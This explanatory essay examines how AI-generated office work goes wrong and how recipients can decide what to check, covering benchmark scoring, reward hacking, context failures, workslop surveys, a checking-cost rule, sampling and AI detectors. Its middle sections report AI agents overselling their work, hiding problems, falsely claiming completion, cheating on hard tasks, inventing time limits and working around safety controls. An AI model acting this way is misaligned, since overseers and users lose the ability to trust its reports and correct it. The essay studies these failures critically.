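| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no deduction for errors | 60 | 70 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | 60 | 40 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | 60 | −20 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that gave 30 false answers is ten points ahead. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by benchmark score will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses.

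Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A guess with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point at a 50% threshold and 3 points at 75%. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

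Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" might still score below a passable answer containing an invented fact. Such scoring also gives a model no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. This matters for office work because the best reply to the manager's two-line request would have been a question about the company's cash.

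Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing. However, we cannot infer how much the scoring has shaped any particular model just from what it rewards. The argument also applies better to an exam question with one right answer than to a twenty-page plan. In a plan, the nearest equivalent to admitting ignorance is a statement such as "we could not find a reliable market estimate", which a grader with a list of expected contents might mark down as an omission.

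### Agents that learn to satisfy the check

Developers also train agents by giving them tasks, checking the results automatically and rewarding the attempts that pass. The check is usually simpler than the task, so an agent can sometimes earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. In a 2016 example that Wen and colleagues cite, an agent steering a boat in a computer game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because that scored points.

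The programming half of their experiment shows a less obvious form of the problem. They rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. After this training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, only the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

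The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. The judges could not easily follow the code, so they had to rely on their tests. Chandna and colleagues point out that a tight limit on program length during training may have encouraged dense code, so the check may not be the only cause.

Written work has no test suite, so another model may grade it against a checklist. If the checklist for a market-entry plan asks for a market size, competitors and a recommendation, an unsourced figure of €340 million satisfies the first item as well as a sourced one would. Some models also mention grading in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's tests and risks, calls written reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the model "verbalized metagaming". Such reasoning doesn't prove cheating, since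 a model may think about its grader and still answer honestly.

### Facts about the workplace that nobody supplied

Even a perfectly trained model would have had no information about the Danish company beyond the manager's two lines. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often use AI at work, including a radiologist, an accountant, a pharmacist and an animator. Eleven demonstrated how they use it or showed past examples.

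The model sometimes suggested childhood diseases when the radiologist asked about a middle-aged man, and it gave a more reasonable list only after the radiologist repeated the patient's age and sex. A corporate researcher asked for doctors who had worked in nuclear medicine in Canada, decade by decade, and got many physicists, apparently because they also use the title "Dr". Both answers had the right form, so seeing the fault required knowing the purpose of the request.

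Developers have responded by giving models more material, such as company documents, earlier conversations and calendars. Moss and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. One is "context rot", in which stored information goes out of date. After a biologist told ChatGPT that a technique could be the best choice for an experiment, it kept recommending that technique even when the biologist asked for alternatives. The other is "context collapse", in which information from separate settings runs together, as when a consultant's tool mixes up two clients whose documents look alike.

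Storing more does not solve this, partly because the relevant passage is harder to find in a longer collection. More fundamentally, much of what people at work call context is not in any document. The director may have ruled out a joint venture over lunch, or may want a cautious plan because the last expansion failed. An agent that could read every company file would find the cash balance but might miss both of these facts.

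The study is small, and its participants came from an online recruitment platform, so it cannot show how often such failures occur. The radiologist said they were not very common. A better request would also prevent several of them, so senders can do more about this cause than about the others. For example, the manager could have attached the accounts and explained what the director had to decide.

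### Overselling, unreported problems and stopping early

These causes help to explain a pattern that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). The essay draws mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's recent models. Greenblatt writes that the models oversold their work, played down or left out problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They also often made sloppy or incomplete work look good, he writes.

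In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not add the interrupt feature or do any testing. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

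A model setting up new computers ran a script that failed with error messages, then reported that the task was done. Another model built test questions that gave away part of the answer and displayed a neat sample without comment, but it identified the fault at once when Greenblatt asked if there were any issues. On larger jobs, the final report often contained a long list of completed items, sometimes with tick marks, and either left out the missing parts or mentioned them where a reader could easily miss them. Some models justified stopping by citing time limits that did not exist.

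According to Greenblatt, these problems are most common in tasks that are large or very difficult, that differ from ordinary software engineering, or that a program cannot easily check. Cheating was most frequent when agents worked alone for a long time on very hard problems. On some sets of tasks like these, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time and did not make the cheating clear in its reports. On conceptual and writing tasks, which are the hardest to check, the models often seemed to barely try. The Polish plan would belong in this last group.

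Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. If graders penalise visible failures more than omissions, a model can learn to skip the parts where it might visibly fail. Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a jumble of habits that earned rewards in training rather than to a deliberate plan to deceive. He says that Anthropic's models did not tell direct, clearly intentional lies in ordinary use, though their reports could be extremely misleading.

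This is one expert's experience, not a measurement. Greenblatt acknowledges using the models in unusual ways, near the limit of what they could do, and expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less. But a reader of the essay reported similar behaviour in AI Village, a public project, where agents in a hacking contest simply marked challenges as complete.

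### Measurements since April 2026

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He predicted that something similar would very likely persist in work on which even experts disagree.

Developers' own figures have moved toward the optimistic forecast. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop is large, but it may overstate the progress among Anthropic's best models, because Sonnet 4.6 is from a less powerful line than the Opus models Greenblatt used.

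The same card also describes failures in everyday work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on it, reports that Anthropic drew on 886 sessions from its internal use and identified six recurring patterns. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

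The evidence for OpenAI's models is harder to interpret. Six days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gives almost no details of the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without such details, outsiders cannot judge how much a better score means.

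False claims of completion therefore appear to be falling, at least for Anthropic's models and on Anthropic's own measures. But these results concern Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may behave differently. The clearest figure comes from programming, where graders can compare a summary with the code, and it may not apply to a market plan.

Greenblatt raises another reason the trend is hard to measure. The behaviour is most common near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit keeps rising. A new model may be honest about every task on a fixed list because those tasks have become easy for it, yet still oversell its work on the harder tasks people now give it.

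### Misalignment or limited ability

Researchers disagree about whether such failures show misalignment, meaning tendencies from training that the developers did not want, or only that the model cannot yet do the work. Greenblatt favours the misalignment explanation but concedes that many of the examples could be a mixture of both. For example, a model may write poor tests to avoid unfavourable results or because it is bad at writing tests.

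The main evidence for misalignment is that the models often identified the gap as soon as Greenblatt asked about it, so they were able to notice it. Their errors also tended to overrate their work. Honest mistakes should sometimes underrate good work, but these models almost never said unprompted that they might have done a bad job.

Limited ability explains other parts of the pattern. Opus 4.5 tended to stop working as it neared the maximum amount of text it could handle at once. Opus 4.6 could handle five times as much and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, and Greenblatt attributes most of that improvement to the higher limit. The limit does not excuse the claim to have finished.

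Inconsistency could also explain some failures, since a model that can do something may not do it every time. The longer the task, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a plan takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A plan could therefore contain a serious fault even if the model had no tendency to hide anything.

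Asking the model whether it finished can help distinguish the explanations, but the question itself may suggest that something is wrong. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues in a piece of work that had none, and it kept asking where the issue was. A fair test would ask a model the same neutral question after 100 finished jobs and 100 unfinished ones. If it reported gaps in 90 of the unfinished jobs and 5 of the finished ones, it could clearly tell them apart, so inability would not explain why it had not mentioned the gaps before being asked. If the counts were 90 and 85, it would mostly be reacting to the question.

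A second test would keep the task the same and vary only what researchers tell the model about who will check the work. If the model includes a budget more often when told that somebody will look for one, it was able to write one all along. If the budget is equally bad either way, limited ability is the better explanation. A model that detects the test could behave differently, so researchers would also need to compare the results with its behaviour in ordinary use.

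Limited ability may be harder for the recipient to detect than skipped work. If a model has skipped the budget and can recognise the omission, asking about it will often reveal the gap. Asking is less useful when the model cannot tell a sound budget from a poor one, because it will give the same reassuring answer about both.

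## Deciding how much checking a piece of work deserves

The director can find some of the gaps in the Polish plan by questioning the manager or the chatbot, but she will have to find others herself. She can't check everything, because tracing every claim in twenty pages might take longer than writing a new plan. Much of the work that reaches her also matters far less than this plan. So she has to decide what would make a piece of work usable, and then how much effort to put into checking whether it is.

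### Writing acceptance criteria first

Acceptance criteria list what the work must contain and what somebody must have checked, and the receiver writes them before the work arrives. They help only if they specify the substance of the task. Many requests describe the format instead, and a chatbot can produce work in the right format from a two-line prompt. Here are two sets of criteria that the director might have given the manager.

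| Subject | Weak criterion | Strong criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Give the market size, with a chart | Say who estimated the market, in what year, and whether the figure includes coffee as well as machines |
| Route | Recommend a way to enter | Compare a distributor, a sales office and an acquisition on cost, speed and control, and explain why two of them lost |
| Competitors | Include a table of competitors | Give each rival's price, and say where and when you found it |
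| Budget | Include a section on finance | Price the first three years from our accounts, and show the month when cash is lowest |
| Risks | Discuss the main risks | Name the result that would make us withdraw, and the date by which we would know |
| Checking | Proofread the document | List the claims that nobody has checked |

The plan she received meets the weak criteria for the market, the route and the competitors, but none of the strong criteria. A chatbot could meet the other three weak criteria in seconds by adding a page about costs and a page about risks and correcting the spelling.

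The list works best if she writes it beforehand. If she starts from the finished plan, she is likely to judge the pages that are there, whereas with a list she will look for the budget. The list also gives the manager, and any model the manager uses, some of the facts about the decision that a two-line prompt leaves out.

Software teams have already moved in this direction, according to Fahn and Li in an article from the University of Hong Kong. The best teams have responded to AI-generated code by putting more work into the specifications and tests that come before it, rather than by reading the code more carefully. The scarce skill becomes "defining what counts as correct." Fahn and Li treat work that depends heavily on judgement as a separate problem, because nobody can specify it formally. A market-entry plan falls somewhere between code and this kind of work. The director can require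 the plan to compare three routes, but she can't write a criterion that guarantees the comparison is wise.

There is a little evidence from offices too. Jeff Hancock, who directs Stanford's Social Media Lab, told Fortune (2025) that teams with high standards, whose members criticise each other's work, experience less workslop. Such teams may also differ in other ways that explain the association.

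Even strong criteria can fail, because if the manager pastes the list into a chatbot, the chatbot may invent reasons for rejecting the sales office. The safest criteria therefore require something that exists outside the document, such as the name of the distributor who quoted a price, or a spreadsheet with formulas that trace back to the company's accounts. An agent that opens the accounts and builds the spreadsheet has done the required work.

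Sometimes the director won't know enough to write the criteria. If she has never entered a foreign market, she may not realise that acquisition is an option. In that case she would do better to ask for a page of rough notes first, and write the criteria after reading them.

### How often people receive workslop

How much to check depends partly on how often work is deficient. The best-known figures come from the survey behind the 2025 article that introduced the word "workslop". BetterUp Labs and Hancock's laboratory surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. They described workslop to respondents without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*.

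*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the question, which asked respondents how much of the work they had received from colleagues in the last month fitted a description. The researchers described work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that appeared to complete a task, but was actually unhelpful or poor, or that the sender seemed to have put too little effort into. They added that such work might be too long, hard to read, fancy or different in tone from normal.

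In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of respondents had received workslop, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. BetterUp's blog post *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, which gives the sample as 1,004, reports that 54% of managers had received it, compared with 38.5% of non-managers.

BetterUp and the Stanford laboratory then extended the survey to Canada and the UK. By March 2026 they had questioned nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the three countries, according to BetterUp's *Workslop: What Canadian leaders need to know*, which gives separate results for Canada but not for the UK. A preprint, also titled *Workslop*, covers 962 American desk workers and gives the time lost per month rather than per incident.

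| Sample | Received workslop | Had sent some | Time lost by those who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1,150 workers (BetterUp) | 40% | 53% | 1 hour 56 minutes per incident |
| US, 962 workers (preprint) | 38% | 52.7% | 3.4 hours a month |
| Canada, to March 2026 (BetterUp) | 44% | 55% | Not given separately |

The results are similar, though the two American rows may include some of the same people. The share who admit to sending workslop seems to depend on how the researchers count. Axios reports that in the same survey, only 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

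BetterUp's most quoted number is a cost of $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 employees. The researchers used respondents' salaries to put the lost time at $186 a month for each affected employee. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the share affected as 41%, so the sum is

$186 × 12 months × 4,100 employees = $9.15 million.

BetterUp describes the $186 both as the cost of an incident and as a monthly cost. If it were the cost of one incident of 1 hour 56 minutes, the average respondent would earn $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. Spread over the preprint's 3.4 hours a month, it comes to about $55 an hour, which is more believable for desk workers. The $186 is therefore probably a monthly cost, covering nearly two incidents.

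### What the surveys leave out

Collins mainly objects that BetterUp did not compare this work with what people would have received without AI. Collins has certainly spent more than two hours a month fixing workslop made by humans, and suspects that people who use AI to produce slop would have produced slop without it, and that the AI version might even be better.

BetterUp has a partial comparison with work done without AI. Alex Liebscher, one of its scientists, told Jacobs, a journalist for an accountancy magazine, that dealing with an incident takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. BetterUp's blog post gives the same difference, alongside a total of 1 hour 51 minutes. If only those 20 minutes count as the cost of AI, the $9.15 million falls to about $1.6 million. The lower figure assumes that the same number of bad documents would have arrived without AI, which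 is doubtful because AI makes them so easy to produce. It also relies on respondents' guesses about how long each incident would have taken if the sender had not used AI.

Collins also objects that the researchers asked about bad AI work but not good AI work. A respondent who lost two hours to a colleague's slides and saved ten by using AI would appear in the results only as having lost time. Collins suggests asking how often people receive helpful AI-generated work and how much time AI has saved them.

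*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed 38,375 American adults, in the summer of 2026, about the time AI saved them. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. That third includes the 9% of all workers who reported saving at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of the hours saved. Even if everyone saved only the minimum for their group, the average across all workers would be about four hours a month. In the preprint, 38% of desk workers lost 3.4 hours a month, which averages 1.3 hours across the whole sample.

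The comparison is rough, since one survey covers all workers and the other only desk workers, and people may exaggerate their savings. Still, it makes it hard to argue from the workslop figures that AI wastes more time than it saves. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* describes a survey by the software company Workday that also found a net gain, with rework using up nearly 40% of the time saved. But the person who saves the time is often not the one who loses it. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, but the director who receives an unusable plan gets none of that time back.

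BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells coaching. Its handout links less workslop to trust within a team and a confident attitude to AI, and remarks that neither "comes from a better AI tool." The handout says that trust reduces workslop by 61%, but a survey taken at one time can't establish that, since good colleagues might both earn trust and send better work. The handout also calls the $9 million a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover, but doesn't mention that it leaves out the benefits too. The company's interest is less of a reason to doubt the count of people who say they received such work.

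A harder problem is that respondents could only report workslop they recognised. De Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop: The Moral Significance of Withholding Effort*, points out that a receiver has to judge both whether the work is inadequate and whether AI made it. The count may therefore include a dull memo that a colleague wrote without AI and miss a convincing plan with an unchecked figure. The receiver also can't safely infer laziness, since an overworked employee who tried hard might send the same document. About 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more capable or intelligent, which Collins takes as a sign that some of the survey answers were careless.

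The surveys suggest that in any month, about four in ten American desk workers receive something from a coworker that they take to be poor AI work, and they say they lose a few hours to it. It also seems to come from a minority of coworkers. De Fine Licht cites Liebscher and colleagues, who found that recipients had received it from 2.2 coworkers on average, about one in five of those they regularly worked with.

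The most useful number for deciding what to check would be the share of work that is deficient, which respondents put at 15.4% on average. If that average includes the 60% who received no workslop, the rest must have judged nearly 40% of their incoming work to be workslop, which seems high for people who report about two incidents a month. If it covers only those who received some, the share across all respondents is about 6%. For an unfamiliar sender, 6% to 15% is a reasonable starting guess, but the director's own experience with a particular manager is better evidence.

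### When a check is worth its cost

Checking has no natural end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, says in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) that people usually know when something they are making is done, but a checker can't tell in advance whether there is a mistake to find or where to look for it.

A simple rule helps with this. Check the work if

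p × d × (L − r) > c

where

- p is the probability that the work is deficient
- d is the probability that the check finds the deficiency, if there is one
- L is the loss from using deficient work
- r is the cost of repairing it
- c is the cost of the check.

Without a check, the receiver loses L whenever the work is deficient, so the average loss is p × L. Every check adds a loss of c. With probability p × d, the check finds a real deficiency, and the receiver loses r on the repair instead of L. The left side of the rule is therefore the average saving from the check.

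Suppose the director receives a report on Polish coffee buyers, with 40 citations, which she will use to choose a city for a $20,000 sales trial. About one such report in ten has been bad enough to waste the money. A check would cost $300 in staff time and find the deficiency seven times in ten, and a repair would cost $1,000. The average saving is

0.1 × 0.7 × ($20,000 − $1,000) = $1,330.

That is well above $300, so she should have the report checked.

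She does not need to know p exactly, because with the other figures fixed, the check is worthwhile if p is above 2.3%. Even the low end of the survey range is more than twice that. If the report came from an analyst whose work fails one time in a hundred, the average saving would be only $133, and she could reasonably skip the check.

The stakes often matter more than the failure rate. Suppose that AI-written minutes of a meeting are deficient three times in ten, and that a bad set costs $300 in confusion if nobody catches it or $100 to repair if someone does. A check that finds 70% of the faults saves $42 on average, so it isn't worth doing if it costs $50. For the full market-entry plan, where a missed mistake might cost $500,000 and a repair $10,000, a 10% failure rate would justify spending up to $34,300 on a check that finds the same share of faults.

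The rule also shows when to stop checking. If the first check of the coffee-buyer report finds nothing, the report is less likely to be deficient, so another check is worth less. The table assumes that each new check costs $300 and finds 70% of the deficiencies that earlier checks missed.

| Check | Probability of a deficiency beforehand | Average saving | Worth $300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $1,330 | Yes |
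| Second, if the first found nothing | 3.2% | $429 | Yes |
| Third, if the second also found nothing | 1.0% | $132 | No |

The second check has to differ from the first. If one person has looked up the citations, it makes sense for the next to call a distributor or rework the figures, because a second look at the same citations will mostly find what the first did. Quick checks should come first. Comparing the report with the acceptance criteria might take ten minutes, and it may show that the report is unusable as it stands, in which case no other check is needed.

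The hardest number to estimate is p. The director could look back at the manager's last 20 reports and count how many had to be redone. She should raise the estimate if the manager doesn't know the subject well enough to notice shallow or wrong output, or if the task was long and unusual. She should also ask what the manager checked. In Lockey and Gillespie's global study, reported in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025), 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

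The rule leaves several things out. A check may waste time by raising a false alarm about sound work, but it may also save time because people who expect a check take more care. Work that could cause a loss large enough to close the company deserves more checking than the rule implies, because the rule relies on an average. L should include losses to others, such as customers, or the rule will lead to too little checking.

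### Checking a sample

The check of the coffee-buyer report might consist of looking up some of its citations. Suppose that 4 of the 40 are bad and that an assistant checks 10 at random. The assistant finds nothing only if all four bad ones are among the 30 left unchecked, and the probability of that is

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 = 0.30.

The probability of finding at least one bad citation is therefore 0.70. It changes a good deal with the number of bad citations and the sample size.

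| Bad citations out of 40 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

Checking a small sample of citations is likely to expose a report full of bad ones, but likely to miss a single bad one. These probabilities can serve as d in the checking rule. If each citation costs $30 to check and a deficient report always has four bad ones, the average gain after the cost of checking is $1,030 for 10 citations, $1,199 for 20, and $700 for all 40, so it is sensible to check about half the citations in this report.

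If the assistant finds one bad citation among the ten, correcting it is not enough. That rate suggests about four bad citations in the whole report, and the other three are probably among the 30 unchecked ones. Even a clean sample calls for some caution, because if nine of the 40 were bad, ten random checks would still miss all nine about 5% of the time.

Sampling misleads when the conclusion depends on one claim. If the choice of city depends on a single estimate of the number of offices there, and that estimate is the only bad one of the 40, a random sample of ten has a 75% chance of missing it. The assistant may instead check citations that don't affect the choice, such as those on the history of espresso. The director should therefore identify the claims that would change her decision if false, have all of them checked, and sample only from the rest.

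A conclusion often depends on several claims all being true, so the risk of error grows with each claim, as it does with each step of a long task. If a sales forecast multiplies three figures, each with an independent 10% chance of being badly wrong, there is a 27% chance that at least one is badly wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant picks citations at random and notices every bad one in the sample. Checking the first ten citations would mostly test the introduction, and the bad ones may all be in the chapter on prices. If the assistant confirms only that each source exists, and so notices half of the bad citations in the sample, the probability of finding at least one of the four falls from 0.70 to 0.42.

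Checking a sample can only test what the author included. The director could have every figure in the Polish plan traced to its source and still not know whether the company can afford to enter Poland, because the plan doesn't include a budget.

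## What style, AI detectors and AI reviewers can tell you

Before paying anyone to check the Polish plan, the director can quickly screen it by reading a few pages for signs of machine writing, running the text through an AI detector, or asking an AI reviewer to grade it. A detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and a reviewer is a model that judges how good a piece of work is.

Whether AI wrote the plan and whether the plan has substance are separate questions. The manager may have dictated a careful comparison of routes for AI to write up, or typed the plan by hand and left out the budget. If the company forbids AI for some documents, it matters in itself whether AI wrote them. Otherwise, the director mainly needs to know whether the plan has substance.

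### Readers who recognise AI text

Some people are very good at spotting AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid people to read 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the other half to matching titles. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing or editing was wrong about only one article.

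Four other readers, who rarely used such models or never used them for writing, judged 60 of the articles and did little better than chance. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about half of the human ones as AI-written. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

One experienced reader is also less reliable than five. Individually, the five caught 59% to 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 1% to 12% of the human ones. The weakest reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and missed every article that o1-pro had written under instructions to sound human.

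The readers most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", followed by sentence patterns such as lists of exactly three items. They also noticed quoted experts who all talked alike. Vocabulary can mislead, because people use these words too. When the experienced readers wrongly flagged a human-written article as AI, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. The clues also go out of date quickly, and the AI text these readers judged came from 2024 models.

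### How often AI detectors are wrong

A detector scores each text and flags it if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (human texts it flags) but more false negatives (AI texts it misses).

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and on matching passages from four AI models. Depending on the genre and model, the three commercial detectors wrongly flagged 0% to 2.4% of the human passages and missed 0% to 7% of the AI ones. Pangram did best, wrongly flagging at most 0.8% and missing at most 2%. The fourth detector, a free one based on an older model, RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on these same passages, so the error rates may be slightly too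 low.

The research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar test with the detectors' default settings in June 2026, using text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly all the AI text written from a short prompt. They did worse when the model was given five passages by one author and imitated that author's style.

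Detectors have more trouble when AI rewrites something that a person wrote. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models reduce scientific abstracts to key points and then expand those points back into abstracts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts and write new abstracts from the full articles. They then ran both sets through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. The table gives the share of AI text that each detector missed.

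| AI text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a short prompt (Epoch AI) | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitating a particular author (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 with improved prose (Karr and colleagues) | 36% | 62% | Not tested |
| Abstracts rewritten from key points (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 6.5% to 80%, depending on the model | Not tested | Not tested |
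| AI versions of 2013–15 abstracts after a humanizer (Karr and colleagues) | 98.5% | 96% | Not tested |

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI. The miss rate depends partly on which model wrote the text. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in that test. Pangram has since replaced the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, and the new one may do better.

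A flag from a good commercial detector is much stronger evidence, because Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts in the same study. But this holds only for a clear "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted as AI.

General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. This matched the current version of Pangram, whose maker employs one of the researchers.

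Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had supplied a document's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, it almost always credited the person. However, it credited a person with the ideas in about 11% of the documents that AI had produced entirely.

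This could help organisations that allow AI editing but want the thinking to be human. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argued in March that detectors could not be used to enforce such a rule for scientific reviews, though newer models may change that. But knowing who had the ideas doesn't show whether they are good. The manager may have thought of using a distributor without help, yet never compared it with a sales office.

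### When a flag leads to a false accusation

Even a low false-positive rate can lead to many false accusations if few people have used AI. Suppose that a company asks 1,000 job applicants for a writing sample and forbids AI. Twenty of them submit AI text, and the other 980 write their own. The company's detector catches 95% of the AI samples and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It therefore flags 19 people who broke the rule and about 10 who did not, and the share of flags that are false is

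(980 × 0.01) / (980 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.95) = 9.8 / 28.8 = 34%.

The share of flags that are false depends on both the detector and how many applicants used AI, as the table shows. A recruiter who knows only that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts therefore can't conclude that a flagged applicant is 99% likely to have cheated. The table assumes that each detector catches 95% of AI samples.

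| False-positive rate | If 20 of 1,000 used AI | If 100 of 1,000 used AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02%, as for Pangram on human abstracts | 1% of flags are false | 0.2% |
| 1% | 34% | 9% |
| 4%, as for Originality.ai in Epoch AI's test | 67% | 27% |
| 30%, roughly the free detector's best result | 94% | 74% |

The company won't know how many applicants used AI, so it can't tell which column applies. Running every sample through several detectors and acting on any flag would increase false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts, and together the detectors flagged 12% of them.

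AI detectors have been especially likely to mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025) describes a test in which seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers but almost none of those by American eighth-graders.

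The risk of a false positive now depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised the rate from 25% to 32% on one detector and cut it from 17% to 8% on another. The study did not cover the leading commercial detectors.

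Even a good detector can flag the work of people who do their own thinking and let AI improve their wording. Pangram flagged 64% of the 2013–15 abstracts whose prose Gemini had improved. Whether such a flag is a false accusation depends on what the rules allow, and Gemini may have done more than correct grammar.

False accusations of AI use can also harm students and professional writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The Authors Guild warns that a writer can lose a contract and their reputation because of a false positive, and says some authors have changed their style to avoid sounding like AI.

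Karr and colleagues recommend treating a flag as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision history and the author's explanation of the work. If the manager can explain why a distributor is better than a sales office, the director also learns something about the plan's reasoning, whoever wrote the text.

### What experts mean by slop

AI detectors are a poor measure of writing quality, as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) found in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* They used the detector Pangram to choose the better text in pairs that people had already compared, assuming that the less AI-like text was better. It chose correctly every time in one set that paired human writing with AI writing, but only 47% of the time when both texts were human and 48% when both were AI, about the same as chance.

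Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, looked at quality more directly. They asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and sorted the answers into three groups:

- Usefulness: whether the text is relevant to the task, and how much information it contains for its length.
- Quality of information: whether the text is accurate, and whether it is biased.
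- Style: whether the text is repetitive or formulaic, hard to follow, or wrong in tone. Tone here includes wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary.

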